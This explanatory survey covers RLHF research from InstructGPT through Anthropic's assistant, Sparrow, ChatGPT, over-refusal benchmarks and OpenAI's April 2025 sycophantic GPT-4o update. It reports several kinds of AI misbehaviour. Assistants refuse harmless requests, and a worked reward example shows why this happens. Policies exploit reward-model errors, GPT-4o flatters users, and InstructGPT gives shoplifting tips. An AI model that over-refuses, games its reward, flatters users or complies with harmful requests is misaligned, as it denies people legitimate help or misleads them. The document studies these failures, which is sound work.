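$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,\,y_w)\;-\;r_\theta(x,\,y_l))}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater ranked higher in each pair, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. Dividing by it keeps a prompt with 9 answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with 4.

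Suppose a rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The model correctly places A first and D last but ties B and C. The tied pair has a loss of 0.69, the four pairs with a difference of 1 have a loss of 0.31 each, and A against D has a loss of 0.13. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.35. Training pushes hardest on the tied pair, raising B's score and lowering C's.

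### The reward, the penalty and the pretraining term

PPO started from a separate supervised model, which had gone through the example answers only twice, with 10% of ordinary pretraining text mixed in. The policy $\pi$ wrote 256,000 answers during training, or about eight for each prompt. The researchers trained it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\,|\,x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

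The first part is the reward with a KL penalty, as in the earlier language-model experiments, with the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the reference. With $\beta = 0.02$, an answer that the policy is 3.3 million times as likely to write as the supervised model loses only 0.3 points of reward. Raters gave poor marks to policies trained with $\beta = 0$, where over-optimisation is most likely, or with $\beta = 2$. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

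The second part, which was new, rewards the policy for accurately predicting $z$, a passage from GPT-3's original training data. Its weight $\gamma$ was 27.8, and training used eight of these passages for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. The researchers added this term because versions without it had lost some of GPT-3's abilities. They use "InstructGPT" to mean the version with this term unless they state otherwise.

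### What raters preferred

Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points).

GPT-3 was at a disadvantage in this test because the users had written their prompts for a model that follows instructions. To give it a better chance, two researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text with examples that would make GPT-3 behave like an assistant, and they chose the text with the highest reward-model score. GPT-3 did better with this text in front of every prompt, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). The results were similar on prompts that users had sent to GPT-3 itself, such as an unfinished list of baby names, although the larger InstructGPT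 models did slightly worse.

Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the models had not merely learned the tastes of their original raters. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. But all the raters came through Upwork or Scale AI, so neither test covers people in general.

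The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers ultimately cared most about these. InstructGPT therefore did well under a standard that differed somewhat from the one it had learned.

### Separating imitation from reinforcement learning

Ratings rose at each step, from GPT-3 to GPT-3 with the introductory text, then the supervised model, then the models trained with PPO. Raters preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time (±2 points). Since the supervised model had already learned to follow instructions from examples, this figure is the best measure of what the reward model and PPO added. The pretraining term made little difference to raters' preferences.

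The comparison doesn't hold human effort constant, however. InstructGPT learned from tens of thousands of rankings in addition to the example answers, and the researchers didn't test how much the supervised model would have improved if raters had spent the time used for ranking on writing more examples.

To compare users' requests with research datasets as training material, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from T0. Raters comparing answers to users' requests preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% (both ±4 points). The supervised model, trained on fewer than 13,000 example answers, also did better than both versions on these requests. The FLAN version won only 29.8% of the time against it, and the T0 version 26.8%.

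Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons for this result. Classification and question answering, which research datasets favour, made up only about 18% of users' requests, while writing new text and brainstorming made up about 57%. Research datasets also have less variety in the kinds of requests users want to make. The test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, so the result applies to OpenAI's customers and might have been different on other tasks. They expected the most general instruction-following model to train on both research datasets and user requests.

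### Invented facts and common misconceptions

Some tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, require the model to use only information in the prompt. On these tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The evidence on general knowledge is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. An automatic grader rated 25% of answers from the largest GPT-3 as both true and informative, compared with 69% for InstructGPT. When people graded the answers, the improvement was small, though statistically significant. The researchers thanked two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic grader exaggerated it. In the introduction to the first version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues still wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the published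 version, they wrote only that it did so more often.

The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, models trained with PPO tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often stated something false.

### Toxicity depends on the request

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and had a program score the continuations. The table gives average scores for the largest models. A higher score means more toxic text.

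| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that prompt the advantage disappeared, and when prompted to be offensive, InstructGPT produced much more toxic outputs than GPT-3. Human ratings agreed with the automated toxicity scores in the first two conditions. These results are consistent with InstructGPT being better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive, and are little evidence that it generally avoids toxic text.

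Human raters judged the supervised model the least toxic but liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it often wrote very short or broken text, which is less likely to contain anything offensive.

### Little change in bias

To measure bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". An unbiased model gives both versions the same probability. The researchers compared the probabilities using *entropy*, which is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as one version becomes dominant. At 90% and 10%, for example, the entropy is 0.47.

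On the pairs about gender and occupation, entropy was 0.735 for the largest GPT-3 and 0.737 for InstructGPT. On a broader set of stereotypes, it was 0.410 and 0.413. When the prompt asked for respect, InstructGPT's entropy fell to 0.696 and 0.243 respectively, lower than GPT-3's, which counts as more bias. But entropy doesn't show which sentence the model prefers, so a model that confidently chose the one contradicting a stereotype would also get a low score. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern except that instructions made the models more certain.

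### The alignment tax

Training on users' requests made the models worse at some standard tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues use the term *alignment tax* for the loss of other abilities that comes with making a model behave as people want. They worried that a large loss would give developers a reason to use models without this training.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, prompted without worked examples. HellaSwag tests whether a model picks the most sensible ending for a description. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about a passage, and their scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

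| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and in translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered very little on DROP. The supervised model had already lost nearly as much there, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause of that loss.

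Strengthening the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler remedy, did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-weight model by raising $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its normal value, and also tried GPT-3 instead of the supervised model as the reference. A likely reason for the failure is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to users' requests, so it does nothing directly to protect abilities that those requests seldom use. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of abilities.

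The pretraining term had limits. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below them. They also warned that using pretraining text can bring back unwanted behaviour found in that text.

A lower score can mean that a model has lost an ability or that it no longer shows the ability in response to a plain prompt. To tell which, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends adding a few worked examples to the prompt. If the ability returns, training had suppressed it, but if even many examples don't help, the model has lost it. The handbook uses the term "alignment tax" only for suppression.

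Ouyang and colleagues' results with worked examples suggest that both suppression and forgetting occurred. On DROP, examples reduced InstructGPT's gap to GPT-3 from 12 points to 2, so most of that loss was suppression. On SQuADv2, the PPO model without the pretraining term trailed GPT-3 by 21 points without examples and by 18 with them, which looks more like forgetting. With the pretraining term and examples, the gap on SQuADv2 disappeared.

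### Later work on the tax

Developers outside the large companies often cannot copy OpenAI's remedy because they don't have the base model's pretraining data. Lin, Lin and colleagues looked for alternatives in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), using an open 3-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on example conversations and then repeatedly fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring of several answers it had written. As the reward rose, the model steadily got worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

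Lin and colleagues compared early stopping, several kinds of penalty and a method that restricts how the weights can change. All of them reduced the tax but also reduced the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise for almost any balance between the two. For example, an equal average turns a weight that was 0.2 before and 0.6 after into 0.4. Varying the averaging ratio between layers worked better still, and the researchers confirmed this on a model with 7 billion weights.

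Because their model's pretraining data was public, they also tried training on it again. Even with four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, this did worse than averaging on two of three groups of tests. The sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may explain the result. The result does not contradict the InstructGPT experiments, which compared the pretraining term with a stronger KL penalty but not with averaging.

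*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) combines the weights at every step of training instead of once at the end, and reports higher rewards and a lower tax than averaging afterwards. The problem was still open in 2026. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes changing the direction of the training updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to monitor standard tests during training and stop when scores fall too far, typically by 2% to 5% on a broad test of knowledge.

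### Code and other languages

InstructGPT could sometimes follow kinds of instructions that were very rare in its training data. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English.

The researchers also showed both models a short program and asked what a list in it was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list in a nearly correct paragraph. But GPT-3 answered this question properly about half the time, so the models differed partly in reliability.

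Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not count successes over a larger set. The examples show that InstructGPT could apply what it had learned beyond ordinary English requests, but not how often it did so. The researchers considered the question important because people cannot supervise a model on every task it might perform.

### A small share of the computing cost

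GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at a quadrillion calculations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and PPO with the pretraining term took 60, together 1.8% of the computation used for pretraining. Because a 1.3-billion-weight model had beaten one more than 100 times larger, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for requests like their customers', training with feedback was at that time a better use of resources than training larger models. They did not publish the total they paid the raters.

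OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) interprets the small amount of training required as a sign that the method mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, much as the later LIMA paper does. With this announcement, on 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API. The API versions used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method, so the InstructGPT paper's results do not describe them exactly.

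### Problems the researchers left open

InstructGPT often accepted false assumptions in prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain return from its altered state, before adding that no scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because too few training prompts contained such assumptions.

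The model also hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result accurately. The feedback was probably the cause, since the researchers had told raters to reward answers that express uncertainty, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general. To fix this, they proposed deliberately collecting prompts on which the model fails. InstructGPT also had trouble with prompts that set several conditions at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

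Ouyang and colleagues said the model had learned the preferences of its raters, of the researchers who wrote the raters' instructions, and of OpenAI's customers, whose prompts it was trained on. The raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and for most of the project the customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. The researchers didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and thought it impossible to satisfy everyone with one model. They suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but noted that such models could still affect everyone else. The data also revealed little about where people disagreed, because most comparisons were judged by only one rater each.

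The researchers thought that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it followed harmful requests. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without being caught, GPT-3 only listed other questions, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. This was predictable, since raters had put helpfulness first during training. The researchers wanted future models to refuse some requests, but saw two difficulties. The same output can be harmful in one application and useful in another, such as when a developer needs toxic text to train a filter. A model that learns to refuse may also start refusing harmless requests.

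## Chat assistants and the conflict between helping and refusing

Harmful requests are harder for a chat assistant to handle than they were for InstructGPT, because a user can rephrase the question, argue with a refusal or work up to the harmful part over several turns. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic were already working on such an assistant when InstructGPT appeared.

### What a prompt alone achieved

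In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, asks for missing details and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and doesn't claim abilities it lacks, such as booking flights. A harmless one avoids offensive text and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, even when the user disguises the purpose. The researchers expected these aims to conflict, and noted that people and cultures disagree about what is harmful.

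Their first attempt used only a prompt, with no training. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's message, so that a base model's most likely continuation was another reply from the same assistant. None of the conversations contained a refusal, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Toxicity rose with model size without the prompt but fell with model size when the prompt was used. The prompt made small models worse at writing code and models with 13 and 52 billion weights slightly better at it.

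Processing 4,600 extra words with every request is wasteful. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gave with it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\;\|\;p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the copy, $C$ the prompt and $X$ ordinary text. The researchers call this *context distillation*. It differs from training the model to imitate the prompt. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the copy predicts that the next text will begin with 64, whereas a model trained to imitate the list does not. Raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

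A prompt gives the model a character to imitate but no information about the limits of its own knowledge, so the result may only look honest. The researchers also found that training on comparisons worked much better than training by imitation when quality varied by degree, as with summaries, and about equally well when an answer was simply right or wrong. The quality of replies in a conversation also varies by degree, which favoured comparisons.

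### Two kinds of conversation

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters chatted with models about anything they liked. At each turn, the rater picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. In one part of the study, raters asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they did *red teaming*, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to get help with harmful acts such as a bank robbery, or to provoke toxic language, and picked the more harmful reply so that they could push further. For training, the less harmful reply counted as the better one.

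| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, usually 16, by reward-model score | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, retrained about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose raters for the quality and variety of their writing, without testing their judgement, and hoped that a large, diverse dataset would make up for rating errors. Raters agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the Reddit summary experiments. The researchers told raters that lying isn't helpful, but the raters seldom checked facts and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

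Unlike InstructGPT, the policy was not trained on example answers written by raters. PPO training started directly from the distilled model, with a KL penalty so weak that it normally reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. As in other RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training.

### Fresh feedback every week

Bai and colleagues tested how far they could trust the reward model by splitting the comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against the first model and scored it with both. Their scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

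To remedy this, they collected comparisons of the newest policy's replies, added them to the old data, and trained a new reward model and policy about once a week for five weeks. This schedule fell between the continuous feedback of the 2019 experiments and occasional large batches. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they often showed raters several versions of the policy at once.

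A controlled experiment tested whether the fresh data helped. One policy learned from 44,000 comparisons of the distilled model's replies, and another learned from the same number split evenly among the three sources in the table. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data cannot explain this preference, but better rating might, because the researchers suspected that their raters had improved during the project. The experiment covered only helpfulness. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the earliest replies and 67% between the latest, so good replies were becoming harder to tell apart.

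### Large models gained on standard tests

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights. After RLHF, the small models did worse on standard tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples and about equally well when it did. They did worse only on a trivia test. The researchers concluded that RLHF does essentially no harm to the performance of large models.

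That conclusion is too broad. InstructGPT's scores fell most on translation and on the reading tests SQuADv2 and DROP, none of which Anthropic used. On HellaSwag, which both groups used, the Anthropic models improved without extra training on pretraining text, while InstructGPT needed it. Neither paper explains the difference. The small models may also have declined because of their reward model rather than their size. It was fitted almost entirely to replies from the 52-billion-parameter model, so it was scoring text unlike its training data.

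The researchers also applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code. The large models then solved more programming problems, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. A prompt with a couple of code examples helped slightly more than RLHF did, so the gain probably came from following instructions better.

### Why the model learned to evade

Reward models fitted only to helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at predicting which of two replies was less harmful. Those fitted only to red-teaming comparisons did equally badly at predicting which was more helpful. Scoring below chance means that what a reward model learned from one kind of comparison led it to favor the wrong reply in the other. For example, if a user asks how to rob a bank, a clear and detailed plan is both the more helpful reply and the more harmful one.

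Reward models trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons could judge both, apparently by first classifying the request and then applying a different standard to each kind. Larger models did this better. When the researchers gave red-teaming comparisons ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest.

Even when trained on mixed data, many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to uneven progress on harmlessness and helpfulness. During training, the average score on red-teaming prompts rose to the top of the range in the reward model's training data, while the average score on helpfulness prompts stayed well inside that range.

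A short refusal is enough for a high score on a harmful request, and the policy only has to recognise that the request is harmful. Helping well requires knowledge of the subject. An invented example shows how this leads to needless refusals. Suppose a refusal scores 3 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, while an answer scores −3 and 1. If $p$ is the chance that the request is harmful, refusing pays when

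$$3p > -3p + 1\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{7}$$

The policy scores higher by refusing even when five out of six such requests are harmless. If it learns to help well enough to score 3 on harmless requests, refusing scores higher only when $p$ is above one third. Better help therefore reduces refusals even if the policy gets no better at recognising harm.

The way raters collected the data made the problem worse. Red-teaming conversations always continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn they contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. The policy learned what to avoid rather than becoming the "hostage negotiator" the researchers had hoped for, a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it.

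Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also advised others to let raters pick the best reply in harmful conversations. In early trials, however, some raters found it confusing to provoke harmful replies and reward harmless ones at the same time. Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the raters' harmlessness judgements with written principles applied by a model.

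The finished assistant was still very helpful, but much harder to provoke than one trained only to be helpful. It declined to say who the most beautiful person is, but gave a full answer when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy. The researchers could make a model avoid almost every sensitive subject or engage with almost all of them by changing the balance between the two goals.

They also tried a filter that doesn't require training the model to refuse. It measures how far the model's internal activity on a prompt is from its activity on ordinary requests for help. A harmful prompt was further away than an ordinary one about 85% of the time, or 94% when the filter was given ten harmful examples. Because harmful requests are rare in normal use, even the better filter could block many harmless ones, and it would tend to block requests that are merely unusual.

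Honesty improved less reliably than harmlessness. In one test, the reward model scored a polished explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an admission of not knowing. The researchers doubted that human feedback was the best way to teach honesty, because raters don't penalise errors that are too subtle for them to notice.

### Sparrow's rules and evidence

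DeepMind addressed both the vague standard and the unchecked facts with Sparrow, a research chatbot it presented in September 2022. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the researchers wrote a list of rules, including bans on threats, harmful advice and claiming to be a person. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules, and raters judged its replies against each rule separately. The researchers used these judgements to train a rule model to detect when a reply broke a rule. They trained a second reward model on participants' choices of the most useful reply, and used both models to train Sparrow.

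A question about one rule is narrower than a question about harm in general, so researchers can see what went wrong from a rater's answer. The two scores also give some protection against evasion, because a refusal breaks no rule but participants will probably prefer an answer if the request was harmless. When a user asked how to hotwire a car, Sparrow declined, gave its reason and offered to talk about something else.

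After training, Sparrow broke its rules 8% of the time when participants tried to trick it into doing so. The original dialogue model broke them roughly three times as often. These figures depend on the rules and on how hard the participants tried, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's results. DeepMind didn't report how often Sparrow refused harmless requests, and a low rate of broken rules could hide such refusals.

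For factual questions, Sparrow could search Google and show the evidence it found. Participants saw replies with and without evidence, so the reward model also learned when a reply needed evidence. Participants judged 78% of Sparrow's answers to factual questions to be plausible and supported by the evidence. As with WebGPT, support from a source doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. DeepMind called the rules preliminary and wanted experts and affected groups to help write better ones.

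### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and described its training as InstructGPT's method with slightly different data (OpenAI, 2022). The training started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year.

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.
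2. Trainers chatted with the resulting model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them to provide data for a reward model.
3. PPO trained the policy against this reward model, and OpenAI repeated the process several times.

The announcement omits the model's size, the number of trainers and comparisons, and the trainers' instructions. It credits RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs but gives no measurements. It also doesn't say whether trainers tried to provoke harmful replies, or how they were supposed to weigh help against harm. ChatGPT's popularity is therefore poor evidence for any one part of the training method. ChatGPT also had a separate filter that warned about or blocked some unsafe content, so it is hard to tell how much of its caution came from RLHF.

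OpenAI was more open about the model's faults. The model was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also stated falsehoods convincingly, and training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Anthropic's experiments showed the same conflict, except that the caution there was meant to prevent harmful statements rather than false ones.

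Example answers didn't solve that problem, because the right answer depends on what the model learned from its training data, but trainers write from their own knowledge. If a trainer correctly describes a small town that wasn't in that data, imitating the answer teaches the model to confidently describe towns it has no information about. If a trainer writes "I don't know" in reply to a question that the model could answer, the model learns to withhold information it has.

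### Measuring needless refusals

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal* or *exaggerated safety*. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this with safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and it found substantial exaggerated safety in several of the best models of the time. It attributes this to the models being too sensitive to certain words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 readily explained how to blow up a balloon or smash a ball, while another left these questions unanswered, claiming they were not meaningful. Changing the general instructions placed before a conversation affected the behaviour, but did not consistently make a model safe without also making it refuse too much.

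Tests that use single questions miss some of the failures that occur in conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds a test with several turns to its single-question test. In one single-question example, the model refuses a harmless request for a translation. In a multi-turn example, a user is learning a language, and the model follows the first instructions but then refuses an equally safe one.

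A model that answers every request has no false refusals, so a low count of them is a good sign only if the model still refuses or redirects harmful requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures false refusals and compliance with harmful requests together, across several test sets and model families. It treats over-refusal as a continuing side effect of safety training and cites evidence from 2025 that models still generalise too broadly from risky words or topics.

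### Rewarding safe partial answers

One response since 2025 has been to allow answers that fall between full help and refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that bases the reward on the content of the model's output. Refusal training relies on the model judging whether the user means harm, which it often can't know. A question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas could come from a worried parent or from someone planning an attack. A safe partial answer can name the products to keep apart and explain what to do after exposure, without giving quantities or a procedure.

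The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then reduces the reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity, and gives credit for direct help or for indirect help such as a safer alternative.

The invented scores from the Anthropic example show why a middle option matters. If a partial answer scores 2 on a harmful request and 0.8 on a harmless one, it has the highest expected reward when the chance of harm is between about 4% and 44%. With only two options, the policy would refuse every request with a chance of harm above 14%.

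*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that the method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Some of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-5, which used the new method, with OpenAI's earlier model o3. The paper's controlled experiments are better evidence, because the two models differ in much more than their safety training. Another limitation is that OpenAI evaluated its own method.

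Researchers still disagree about whether partial answers should replace refusals. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), refusal training can be shallow and brittle, and a growing number of methods train models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its method still refuses harmful requests, but it adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes so that the reply explains the refusal and offers something constructive. This is close to the hostage negotiator behavior that Anthropic's researchers wanted in 2022.

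## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT, that made the model too agreeable. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

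### How the update reached users

According to the second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates with several rewards. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier chats and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

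The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The experts who talk with each new model before release didn't report sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

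OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and released the update because the users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, and this model had been trained to earn thumbs-up votes, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

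### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The blogger Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed on 2 May.

The second account documents the order of events, the test results and the decision to release, but its explanation of the causes is more tentative. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' votes had probably made the shift larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

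OpenAI published no measurements of these effects and did not report retraining the model without the new reward. In its first account, OpenAI also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an established part of training, so it is unclear how much more they counted in this update. The votes are a plausible but unproven cause of the flattery.

An invented example shows how an added reward can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the reward from users' votes scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the honest one. If the votes make up 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5 points. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. Training favours the flattering answer once the votes make up more than 40%, even though neither reward has changed.

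### How a small preference grows

A single reward model can also produce sycophancy if raters slightly favour agreement. Suppose a user says something false, and the model either agrees or corrects the mistake. Raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, perhaps because it is friendlier. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20$$

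Training then maximises the score minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The table shows the result for a model that agreed 20% of the time before training.

| Strength of the penalty | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
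| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Although the raters were almost evenly divided, the optimal model under a weak penalty agrees nearly every time. In practice, training usually stops before reaching this optimum, and answers differ in other ways besides whether they agree.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the general conditions for this effect. It is small when the original model hardly ever agrees with false claims. At a penalty of 0.1, a model that agreed with them 0.1% of the time would end at only 0.7%.

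Training doesn't always increase sycophancy even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. They then choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time overall, but its average score is lower because the tenth comparison counts as a loss of 4.6 points and each of the others as a gain of only 0.4. Mild training would therefore reduce sycophancy, though strong training might still increase it if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores.

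Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct facts for each question. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. A reward model's effect on a policy's sycophancy can therefore vary by subject.

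### Evidence from 2022 and 2023

Researchers had measured sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had models read a user's short description of themselves and their views, then choose between two answers to a question of opinion. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, summarise that study as finding that large base models already tended to choose the user's view, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Shapira and colleagues cite the 2022 study as evidence that sycophancy tends to grow with model size.

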